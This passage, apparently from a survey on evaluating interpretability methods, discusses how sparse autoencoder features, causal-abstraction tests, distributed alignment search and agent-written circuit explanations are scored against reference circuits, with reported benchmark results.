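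Weighting features by activation also determines how much rare features matter, so a score that counts every feature equally would measure something quite different. In dictionaries for three larger models, the least active features together had about 10 percent of the squared activation but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the cost.

### Supervised features as a reference

The IOI task makes it possible to build reference features for a real model, because researchers can label every prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, they computed a feature

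$$u_{a=v} = \text{mean}(x \mid a = v) - \text{mean}(x).$$

The dataset has 216 names, and there is one feature for each possible correct name, one for each possible repeated name and one for each order. The model's activation on a prompt is approximately the overall mean plus the three features that apply to that prompt. Changing the correct name from "Mary" to "Anna" means subtracting the correct-name feature for "Mary" and adding the one for "Anna".

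Makelov and colleagues first checked that this dictionary describes GPT-2 Small well. They compared each edit with inserting the activations from a prompt that had the new attribute. The model made the same prediction after both in more than 80 percent of cases at every stage of the circuit they tested. This agreement makes the dictionary a much stronger reference than a list of concepts that seem plausible to people, though other sets of features might describe the same activations equally well.

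They then used three tests to compare sparse autoencoders with the supervised dictionary.

- *Approximation:* Replace activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and check whether the model can still do the task. Then remove the reconstructed part and check whether performance falls as far as it does under mean ablation.
- *Control:* Try to change one attribute by removing and adding a limited number of features. A search chooses the features separately for each prompt, without using any labels for them.
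- *Interpretability:* Find the description that best predicts when a feature fires, and score it by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Then check whether features with good descriptions affect the output as expected.

The control test needs no matching rule, so a dictionary can score well on it even if it groups the same information differently. The interpretability test allows merged features because a description can be a list of names, but it limits the list to ten for autoencoders trained on IOI prompts. Without a limit, "any of the 216 names" would perfectly describe a feature that fires on every prompt.

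Autoencoders trained on IOI prompts approximated the activations significantly worse than the supervised dictionary, but still fairly well. Makelov and colleagues could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name by editing up to six features. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text approximated the activations less well, and Makelov and colleagues often had to edit 32 or more of their features to get a noticeable effect.

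A control experiment casts further doubt on the web-text dictionaries. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on IOI prompts with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These allowed much less control than ordinary autoencoders trained on the same prompts, but about as much as those trained on web text. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from 2026, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random start scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better training might have widened the gap.

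### Occlusion and over-splitting

Some reference features were missing altogether. One name mover head's attention depends on both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either one changes the logit difference by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues often recovered a feature for every correct name, but never for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names, even with a lenient F1 cut-off of 0.5. They tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 features and 100,000 training prompts, which outnumber the possible combinations of names and order.

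They call this *feature occlusion* and think it happens because the features for the correct name are slightly larger. When they subtracted part of those features from the activations before training, the autoencoder found more features for the repeated name. A lenient matching rule can't correct for occlusion, because the missing features have no good counterpart.

The autoencoders had the opposite problem with the order of the names, splitting it into ten or more features even though it has only two values. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts that had the same order but no other obvious meaning in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. The features were more similar across seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so random variation in training can't fully explain them.

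Such splits can reduce the training loss. Makelov and colleagues made artificial data from two overlapping clusters of points, for which the obvious dictionary has two features. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly placed features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary at every sparsity penalty they examined. More data would not change this, because their estimates are for unlimited data.

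The score for such splits depends on whether the scorer groups features before or after applying the threshold. Suppose ten features divide the IOI prompts evenly, with five features for each order. Each has perfect precision for its order but a recall of only 1/5, and so an F1 of 0.33. A scorer who first discards every feature with an F1 below 0.5 will have none left, while one who first combines the five features for each order will get an F1 of 1. However, if features can be combined freely, enough narrow ones can match almost any variable. Testing whether the five features act as one variable is a separate step that requires intervening on the whole group.

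### Features that are neither splits nor merges

Makelov and colleagues describe some useful dictionaries that matching rules score incorrectly. For example, a dictionary might represent "Mary" as the sum of a feature for female names and a smaller correction specific to Mary. If the two are perpendicular and the female-name feature is twice as long, the correction has a cosine of 0.45 with the reference feature for "Mary". A threshold of 0.7 would reject the correction, even though changing one name to another would require swapping at most two features.

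Another possible dictionary arranges all 216 names in a circle and has one feature for each pair of neighbours. Each name activates two features, and each feature fires for two names. If the names are equally common, every feature has an F1 of 2/3 for each of its names. With a cut-off of 0.5, one-to-one assignment can pair every name with its own feature and give perfect scores, even though no feature represents just one name. The group rule puts all 216 names and all 216 features in one group, which is no more informative. Makelov and colleagues think the autoencoders they trained resemble this kind of overlapping arrangement more than any other they considered.

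Artificial data allow a stricter test because the true features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated activations from 256 features in a 64-dimensional space, so the features had to overlap. Most were active on about one input in 32. In many runs, some features were "children" that could fire only together with a "parent", which should produce absorption. In theory, the best dictionary for one parent and one child has one feature for the parent and one for the sum of the two.

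Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with 256 or 512 features. A true feature counted as recovered only if one-to-one assignment gave it a match with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge was a recovered direction that lay very close to a combination of two true features without being close to either alone. The results were:

- No run recovered all 256 features, and no run contained a single merge.
- Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches occurred, or 0.42 percent.
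- Splits appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 features, and in none of the others.
- Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout.

Another 3,300 runs with a more standard training procedure also produced no full recoveries and no merges, so a rule that forgives merges of two features would have made no difference. The recovered features were mostly diffuse mixtures that fitted neither category. However, a third of these dictionaries had only 128 features and could not have recovered all 256.

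The threshold would have made a large difference. In one setting, the median true feature had a cosine of 0.73 with its best match, so more than half of the true features would count as found under the best-match rule with a threshold of 0.7. With one-to-one assignment and a threshold of 0.95, only 0.5 percent counted as found. Good reconstruction would not have revealed the problem.

However, these autoencoders were hardly sparse, with between 23 and 48 percent of their features active on a typical input, at least ten times the true share. By contrast, the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had about 40 active features out of as many as 98,304. Plascencia's results are therefore better evidence about matching thresholds than about how well such dictionaries recover a language model's features.

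### Same direction, different inputs

Two recovered features can also look like parts of a single split feature under one similarity measure and unrelated under another. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe two features in a dictionary for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their directions is 0.74, but they fired on 316 and 57 tokens and shared only seven. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount.

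Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5 percent were sharded, meaning they fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3 percent, one feature's positions lay mostly within the other's, as they might after absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that one kind of similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. A circuit usually includes claims about when a part acts and what it writes, so a scorer should report both similarities.

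The most important features may be the hardest to match. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's features by their average share of the total activation. In the median dictionary, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as average. They were also slightly harder to describe, though not in every type of autoencoder. Given a written description of a feature, a language model put three texts in the right order of activation 61.8 percent of the time for the top quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest. The duplicates are a bigger concern for scoring because one-to-one assignment counts each extra copy as a false positive.

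### No canonical dictionary size

A single correct dictionary would remove many of these difficulties, but Leask and colleagues argue that no sparse autoencoder is likely to provide one. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. In their experiments, small dictionaries were incomplete and large ones were not atomic.

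To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding a feature with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the feature carried new information. Adding a feature with a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information already there. For features with close counterparts, they used the group rule with a cosine threshold of 0.7 and swapped whole groups at once. Some groups contained splits, and in others one feature from the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one.

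Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. If the smaller dictionary were the reference, these 657 would count as errors and precision would be at most 57 percent, even though they generally improved the reconstruction.

To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. This second autoencoder had 2,304 more basic directions and described each original direction as a combination of about four of them. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

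The evidence that small dictionaries miss information is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain only compounds. The basic directions explained 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may well include something specific to Einstein. Even if a direction can be written as a sum of meaningful parts, the model may still use it as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. In a benchmark, that would mean fixing the size of the reference before comparing methods.

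Zhang and Wang treat a one-to-one match between features and concepts as ideal, but they run into the same problem. A dictionary with fewer features than concepts must omit or mix some concepts, and one with more must contain duplicates or features that never fire. The right number of features depends on how finely one divides the concepts, and nobody has a complete list of concepts for a real language model.

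### Hierarchical dictionaries

One response is to learn several levels of detail at once. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced by Bart Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, train nested portions of a dictionary so that each portion must reconstruct the activations using only its own features. This encourages the smallest portion to keep general features intact, because it can't use the more specific features outside it.

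Cao and colleagues go further and give each feature in their Tree SAE an explicit place in a hierarchy. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, so it can't fire in the parent's place. Their training loss also encourages the parent's direction to resemble the child's concept. Features that fire together can still represent unrelated concepts. For example, one feature for times of day had a "child" that fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", always when the parent was only weakly active.

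In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders had less splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Features with the same parent in the Tree autoencoder fired together less than 3 percent of the time, which suggests they cover different cases.

The main advantage for scoring is that the groups exist before anyone looks at the reference. If g1 and g2 share a parent, f1 can match that parent. A reference with finer features can match the children instead. But researchers still choose the number of levels and how many features each contains, so a hierarchy doesn't make the dictionary canonical. The Tree SAE also has many features that never fire, and some of its parent-child pairs have unrelated meanings.

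A tree also gives each feature only one parent, so a feature for blue squares can go under "blue" or "square" but not both. If the reference has separate features for colour and shape, the blue-square feature should count towards both.

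## Testing by intervention whether a group of units is one variable

Swapping a whole group's values between inputs tests whether the network uses the group as one variable. This tests it more directly than a matching rule, which compares the units' directions or activations. Suppose the reference has a variable for the order of two names, and a method returns ten features that seem to carry it. When all ten are set to the values they take on a sentence with the names in the other order, the output should change as the reference predicts. If it does, the group matches the variable, however many features it contains.

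### When a reference is a coarser version of a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this idea into a definition. They describe both the network and the reference as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The reference is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the reference.

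An alignment specifies which interventions correspond. For each reference variable $X$, it contains a set of network units $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that converts their values into a value of $X$. The sets can't overlap, and units that belong to no variable go into a leftover set. The requirement is then

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ uses the functions $\pi_X$ to translate that state into values of the reference variables, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the reference after the corresponding intervention.

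Every alignment breaks down into three operations, applied in this order:

1. *Marginalisation* drops variables. Anything that depended on a dropped variable now depends directly on that variable's own inputs.
2. *Variable merge* combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values.
3. *Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same value.

Geiger and colleagues explain value merges using a philosopher's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" loses no information relevant to whether the bird pecks. If the bird pecked only at crimson, the merge would fail because "red" could lead to either pecking or not pecking.

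This definition doesn't penalize a circuit for splitting one reference variable across several units, because the set for a variable can contain any number of units. But a unit that mixes two reference variables can't count for both, because the sets can't overlap. A scorer can merge those two variables in the reference, but a match then supports only the coarser claim.

### One merge that passes and one that fails

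A small network from Geiger and colleagues computes the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden units and an output:

$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3).$$

For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

We can simplify the network by dropping $Y_3$, so that the output reads $x_1 + x_2$ directly, and merging $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into one variable. This variable could represent the gap between the numbers, $Y_1 + Y_2$. The output is then half the sum of the gap and the two inputs. Or the variable could represent which number is larger, which depends on whether $Y_1$ is positive. The output is then a copy of that number. Both versions give the right answer on every input.

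An interchange intervention distinguishes them by running the network on inputs 5 and 3 while setting $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to 0 and 3, the values they take on inputs 1 and 4.

| Merged variable | Its value on 1 and 4 | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the numbers | 3 | (3 + 5 + 3)/2 = 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Which number is larger | the second | 3 | 5.5 |

The first merge passes this test and every other swap, because the output depends on $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ only through their sum. The second fails because the network doesn't use the information about which number is larger, even though the two units reveal it perfectly. The second merge holds on ordinary inputs but not when the merged units take their values from another input, though Geiger and colleagues present it as a valid abstraction.

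### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the reference give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that scores 100 percent on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The reference has one true-or-false variable for each pair, and each corresponds to four hidden neurons.

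Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Replacing the first four neurons with their values from an input whose first pair doesn't match should change the answer to "true", and it does. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and the network gives the predicted answer for every combination, including those where both variables are replaced, each with its value from a different input.

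Accuracies below 100 percent are harder to interpret. Some swaps should leave the output unchanged, and units with no effect on the output pass all of those. An accuracy of 60 percent may therefore be little better than what such units would score, depending on how many of the swaps should change the output.

### Learning a subspace for a variable

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units belong to a variable, and the variable may be spread across all the neurons in a layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a subspace for it. The researcher chooses a reference variable, a hidden vector in the network and a number of dimensions $k$. The search starts from $k$ random perpendicular directions, which form the rows of a matrix $R$, and repeats the following steps:

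1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the reference on the base input, with the variable set to its value on the source input. The result is the target output.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace the part of the hidden vector that lies in the subspace with its value from the source:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}).$$

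4. Adjust $R$ to make the target output more likely, keeping its rows perpendicular and of length 1.

This method fits the alignment to the network without changing the network's weights. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. InterpBench's training does the reverse, using similar swaps to fit a network to a fixed alignment.

DAS avoids the thresholds needed to project neurons onto heads or match features by cosine. But it optimises the same kind of result that the final test measures. A good score shows that the subspace can control the output as predicted, but showing that the network normally uses the subspace that way requires further evidence.

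### Results from MIB

MIB has a second track that scores methods this way. Mueller and colleagues compared learned subspaces with groups of existing units. For neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream) and features from publicly available dictionaries, they trained a mask to select the group that best matched the reference variable.

One variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Some tests distinguish it from the variable for the answer itself by using a source question with both a different answer position and different choice letters. If the base question lists its choices as A to D and the source's answer is in second place, swapping the position variable should produce "B", while swapping the answer variable should produce the source's letter.

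The other variable is the carry in two-digit addition. The model normally answers 42 to 17 + 25. If the carry variable is given its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer should become 32.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer-order results are for easy school science questions.

| Variable and model | Learned subspace | Masked neurons | Masked dictionary features | Whole vector |
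|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer order, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Learned subspaces did best on answer order, but they had an advantage because DAS uses the reference to construct their directions, while the masks can only choose among existing units. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper bound for methods that build their units without the reference. The comparison between neurons and dictionary features is fairer because both used the same masking procedure. The features did worse than neurons on answer order in both models, which is evidence against the assumption that dictionary features are closer than neurons to a model's real variables, at least for these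 dictionaries.

The last column shows how a very coarse match can pass. Swapping the whole vector at its best layer in Gemma was right 74 percent of the time. For the variable that stores the answer, the same swap reached 100 percent in both models. If a layer's vector contains little besides the answer, replacing all of it will transfer the answer without showing which part of the vector carries it.

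The carry results are poor for every method. Half of the tests use random source sums, and about half of those leave the carry unchanged. The other half always require a new answer, so a subspace with no effect would score about 25 percent. Mueller and colleagues consider Gemma's results no better than chance and Llama's a faint sign of success. The models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate. A low score may therefore be due to an error in the reference rather than a failure of the method.

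MIB also tests the name and position signals in the IOI circuit's S-inhibition heads. Mueller and colleagues wrote a reference with one variable for each signal and measured how far the network's logit difference was from the reference's prediction. When they assigned whole heads to the variables, the best arrangement gave three heads to position and one to the name, with mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. Learned subspaces reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08, so they separated the two signals better than whole heads did, though the improvement for position was small.

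### Maps that are too flexible

DAS only rotates the hidden vector, so it can find only variables that lie in a linear subspace. Some variables may not, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. A natural extension is to pass the hidden vector through a flexible invertible map, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test nearly meaningless. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

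- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

If the hidden vector identifies the input, a powerful enough map can calculate any variable from it. If each output has some hidden vector that produces it, the inverse map can return one that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the vector it is given.

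The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used IOI sentences and a reference whose one variable is whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Their flexible map, a reversible neural network with up to eight layers, reached 100 percent accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. It also aligned the reference with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had not learned the task.

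The layer where a variable appears to be can depend on the map used to find it. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps gave a much worse match at the third layer than at earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with a flexible map. Linear maps alone might suggest that the variables are present only in the earlier layers.

This objection has limits, because the theorem proves that a suitable map exists but not that it can be learned from a reasonable amount of data. For one algorithm on the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map, probably because the flexible map was still too small. In the IOI experiments, the maps worked on new sentences but failed on names absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, since a map that has found the model's own variable for name order shouldn't depend on particular names.

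Restricting the map to linear functions is another safeguard. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may learn part of it.

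The problem already affects benchmark results. In the competition based on MIB, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS, and on a task about cities, the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues, who report this result, call for more controls to rule out the possibility that the method itself learned the variable instead of finding it in the model. The most flexible version did no better on this task than a simpler one, which is somewhat reassuring. A direct control would be to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights and report the difference between the two scores.

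### Subspaces that wake a dormant path

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden neurons that simply copies its input:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

Neuron $h_3$ carries the signal. Neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

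We can run the network on 1 and swap in the value from 5 only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. The swap splits that difference equally, adding 2 to each neuron, so the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. This direction has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, although neither of its neurons contributes to the network's normal output.

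Language models have many dimensions in which this effect can occur. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position of the names in IOI in the MLP block of layer 8, and another in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP block contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues then swapped values between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names.

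| What the swap replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden vector | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole hidden vector slightly strengthened the original answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction really carries the variable. The residual-stream direction passed the corresponding test, reducing the logit difference by 127.5 percent, and they consider it a faithful representation of position.

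Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. The toy network partly supports the first point because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden layer gives an equivalent network in which the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the other two directions are disconnected and dormant. The labels therefore depend on the choice of coordinates.

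Makelov and colleagues think real models are different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The block could also contain two subspaces that both carry the variable and normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because it would have to be true of almost every MLP block between two communicating components.

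The MLP result is still a problem for scoring, even if "illusion" is too strong a word. A group of units can pass a test that the component containing it fails, and a scorer who tests only the group won't notice. Running the swap on the whole component as well takes little extra work. When the two results disagree, the scorer should check for a disconnected part before giving credit for the location.

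### Credit for part of the inputs

If a reference variable passes 70 percent of swaps, the reference might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might be misleading for all of them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gave an early way to tell these cases apart, which is to find the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds in both directions. This standard is strict because a single failed swap between two inputs keeps them out of the same set.

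Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow different references for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test several possible intermediate variables. Up to layer 4, the model stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it stored only their total. In the layers between, variables such as the sum of the first two numbers matched partly, so the model may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

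One candidate, the total of all three numbers, passed every test at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it is just the answer, so it fits perfectly but doesn't explain how the network computes that answer. They therefore score a combined reference on both faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy, and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial model.

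To build the combination, they set a minimum accuracy and test each candidate on every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each candidate, they build a set of inputs one at a time, starting with those that pass most often, and stop before the average accuracy falls below the minimum. They assign the largest of these sets to its candidate, then repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial model.

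A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When the minimum accuracy was 100 percent, some single variables covered at most half of the inputs, while combinations covered 75 percent and another combination covered 88 percent. When the minimum was 80 percent, every candidate covered all the inputs by itself.

These coverage figures need a baseline too. The variable X′, the value of X after its optional "not", is true for 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping X′ among those 32 should never change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would pass every test on them. A second variable records whether the "not" before X is present, and half of the other 32 inputs have the same value for it. Another subspace with no effect could therefore cover 16 more inputs, giving 50 percent coverage for one variable and 75 percent for two, the same as the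 first set of results.

The learned subspaces do have some effect. They pass at least 80 percent of swaps across all inputs, compared with about 75 percent for an inactive subspace. The 88 percent combination also covers more than inactive subspaces could in this way. But the margin is smaller than it appears from the coverage figures. Coverage would be more informative if each set had to contain inputs with different values of its variable, so that some swaps had to change the answer.

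## The right component with the wrong role

Suppose Method 1, which returned exactly the two heads on the toy network's reference path, also labels each head's role. It correctly labels A as detecting the repeated name, but labels C as suppressing a name when C copies one. Comparing its list of heads with the reference list would still give it a perfect score. A fuller evaluation needs two scores, *location credit* for naming the right parts of the network and *role credit* for correctly describing what those parts do.

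### Combining location and role

Method 1 gets 2/2 for location and 1/2 for roles, which average to 0.75. A stricter score counts a reference head only if the method both found it and described it correctly, which gives 0.5.

With the average, Method 1 would still get 0.5 for finding the right heads even if it had described both wrongly. This may be reasonable if a person will study the heads anyway. The stricter score suits someone who will act on the explanation. For example, a user who believes that C suppresses the name it attends to would expect that ablating C would make that name more likely, when it would actually become less likely.

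Let $r$ be the share of reference heads that a method found, and $q$ the share of the heads it found that it also described correctly. The average is $(r+q)/2$, and the stricter score is $r \times q$. A reader can't tell from either score alone whether the method missed heads or misdescribed them.

| Result | Location $r$ | Role $q$ | Average | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C found, one role right | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
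| Only A found, its role right | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A and C found, both roles wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same combined scores, although one method needs a better explanation and the other a better search. Reporting $r$ and $q$ separately is more informative. Even then, a method can raise $q$ by leaving out components it can't explain, and extra heads don't lower either number, so precision is still needed.

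An assigned role can also be partly right. Method 1's description of C is correct that C attends to a name and affects its score, but wrong about the direction of the effect. In the IOI circuit, that direction is the main difference between name movers and negative name movers.

### AgenticInterpBench

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark that tests only roles. An agent receives the correct components of a circuit and must say what each one does. The benchmark has 84 circuits from InterpBench with 163 components in total, between one and ten per circuit. The circuits come from known programs, so each component can be traced to the program variable it computes. Each component is labeled with a short written description and one of five tags.

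| Tag | Type of component | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP block | 72 | transforms the value at each position separately |
| Combiner | MLP block | 33 | merges two or more signals into one |
| Indicator | MLP block | 15 | detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal |
| Aggregator | attention head | 32 | summarises several positions, for example by counting |
| Router | attention head | 11 | moves content from one position to another |

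The designers also built an agent called HyVE, which works on one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a role and writes code for an intervention to test that role. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. After it has worked through all the components, it chooses the tags and describes the whole circuit's task.

Tags are scored as either right or wrong. Two language models score each written description 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly correct and 2 if it is correct. The benchmark keeps the lower score, because its designers consider crediting a wrong claim about a mechanism more harmful than giving too little credit to an incomplete one. The results are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

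They ran HyVE with four language models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The last two rows below are baselines calculated from the tag counts.

| Model running the agent | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
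| Always "mapper" | 0.44 | – | – |
| "Mapper" for MLP blocks, "aggregator" for heads | 0.64 | – | – |

Each tag belongs to only one type of component, and the agent knows which type it is looking at, so a suitable baseline is to guess the most common tag for each type. This is right for 104 of 163 components, or 64 percent. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above that baseline, and even Claude's 0.79 closes only about two fifths of the gap between it and a perfect score. All four agents seem to do well against the weaker baseline of always guessing the single most common tag, which is right for 72 components, or 44 percent.

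The tags are also too coarse to catch an error like Method 1's. A head that moves a name to the last token could be tagged as a router whether it raises or lowers the name's score.

Descriptions are a better test of roles. In the circuit for the running fraction of "x" tokens, an MLP block marks each "x" and a head averages the marks by attending equally to all positions so far. An agent correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the "x" positions, so its description got 1 out of 2. An average score of 0.5 could mean that every description was partly right, or that half were right and half wrong.

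Taking the lower score made the results a little stricter. Claude's descriptions scored 0.58 this way, compared with 0.59 with GPT-5.4 as the only judge and 0.68 with only Gemini. The judges also agreed fairly well with people. On 68 descriptions, the lower human score and the lower machine score had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This check matters because van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that scores from judged explanations of dictionary features aren't stable enough to compare across papers. Much of the variation came from choices in the scoring procedure.

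Task accuracy gives little information about roles, since an agent can often infer the task from the example inputs and outputs it receives. HyVE's designers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 circuits. Both had a task accuracy of 0.767, but Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In another four, it worked out the task without loading the model.

An agent can also write a good description without testing it. When HyVE's designers removed its testing stage, description quality fell by at most 0.07, but they still consider testing necessary before anyone accepts an explanation.

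### An arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

The designers also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, using a circuit that adds three numbers. The circuit has five attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token, three MLP blocks and two later heads. The designers established the reference roles themselves through interventions on 99 addition problems. Four of the ten components appear to promote the answer but are barely needed, and the designers kept them to see whether the agents would notice.

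| Model running the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 |

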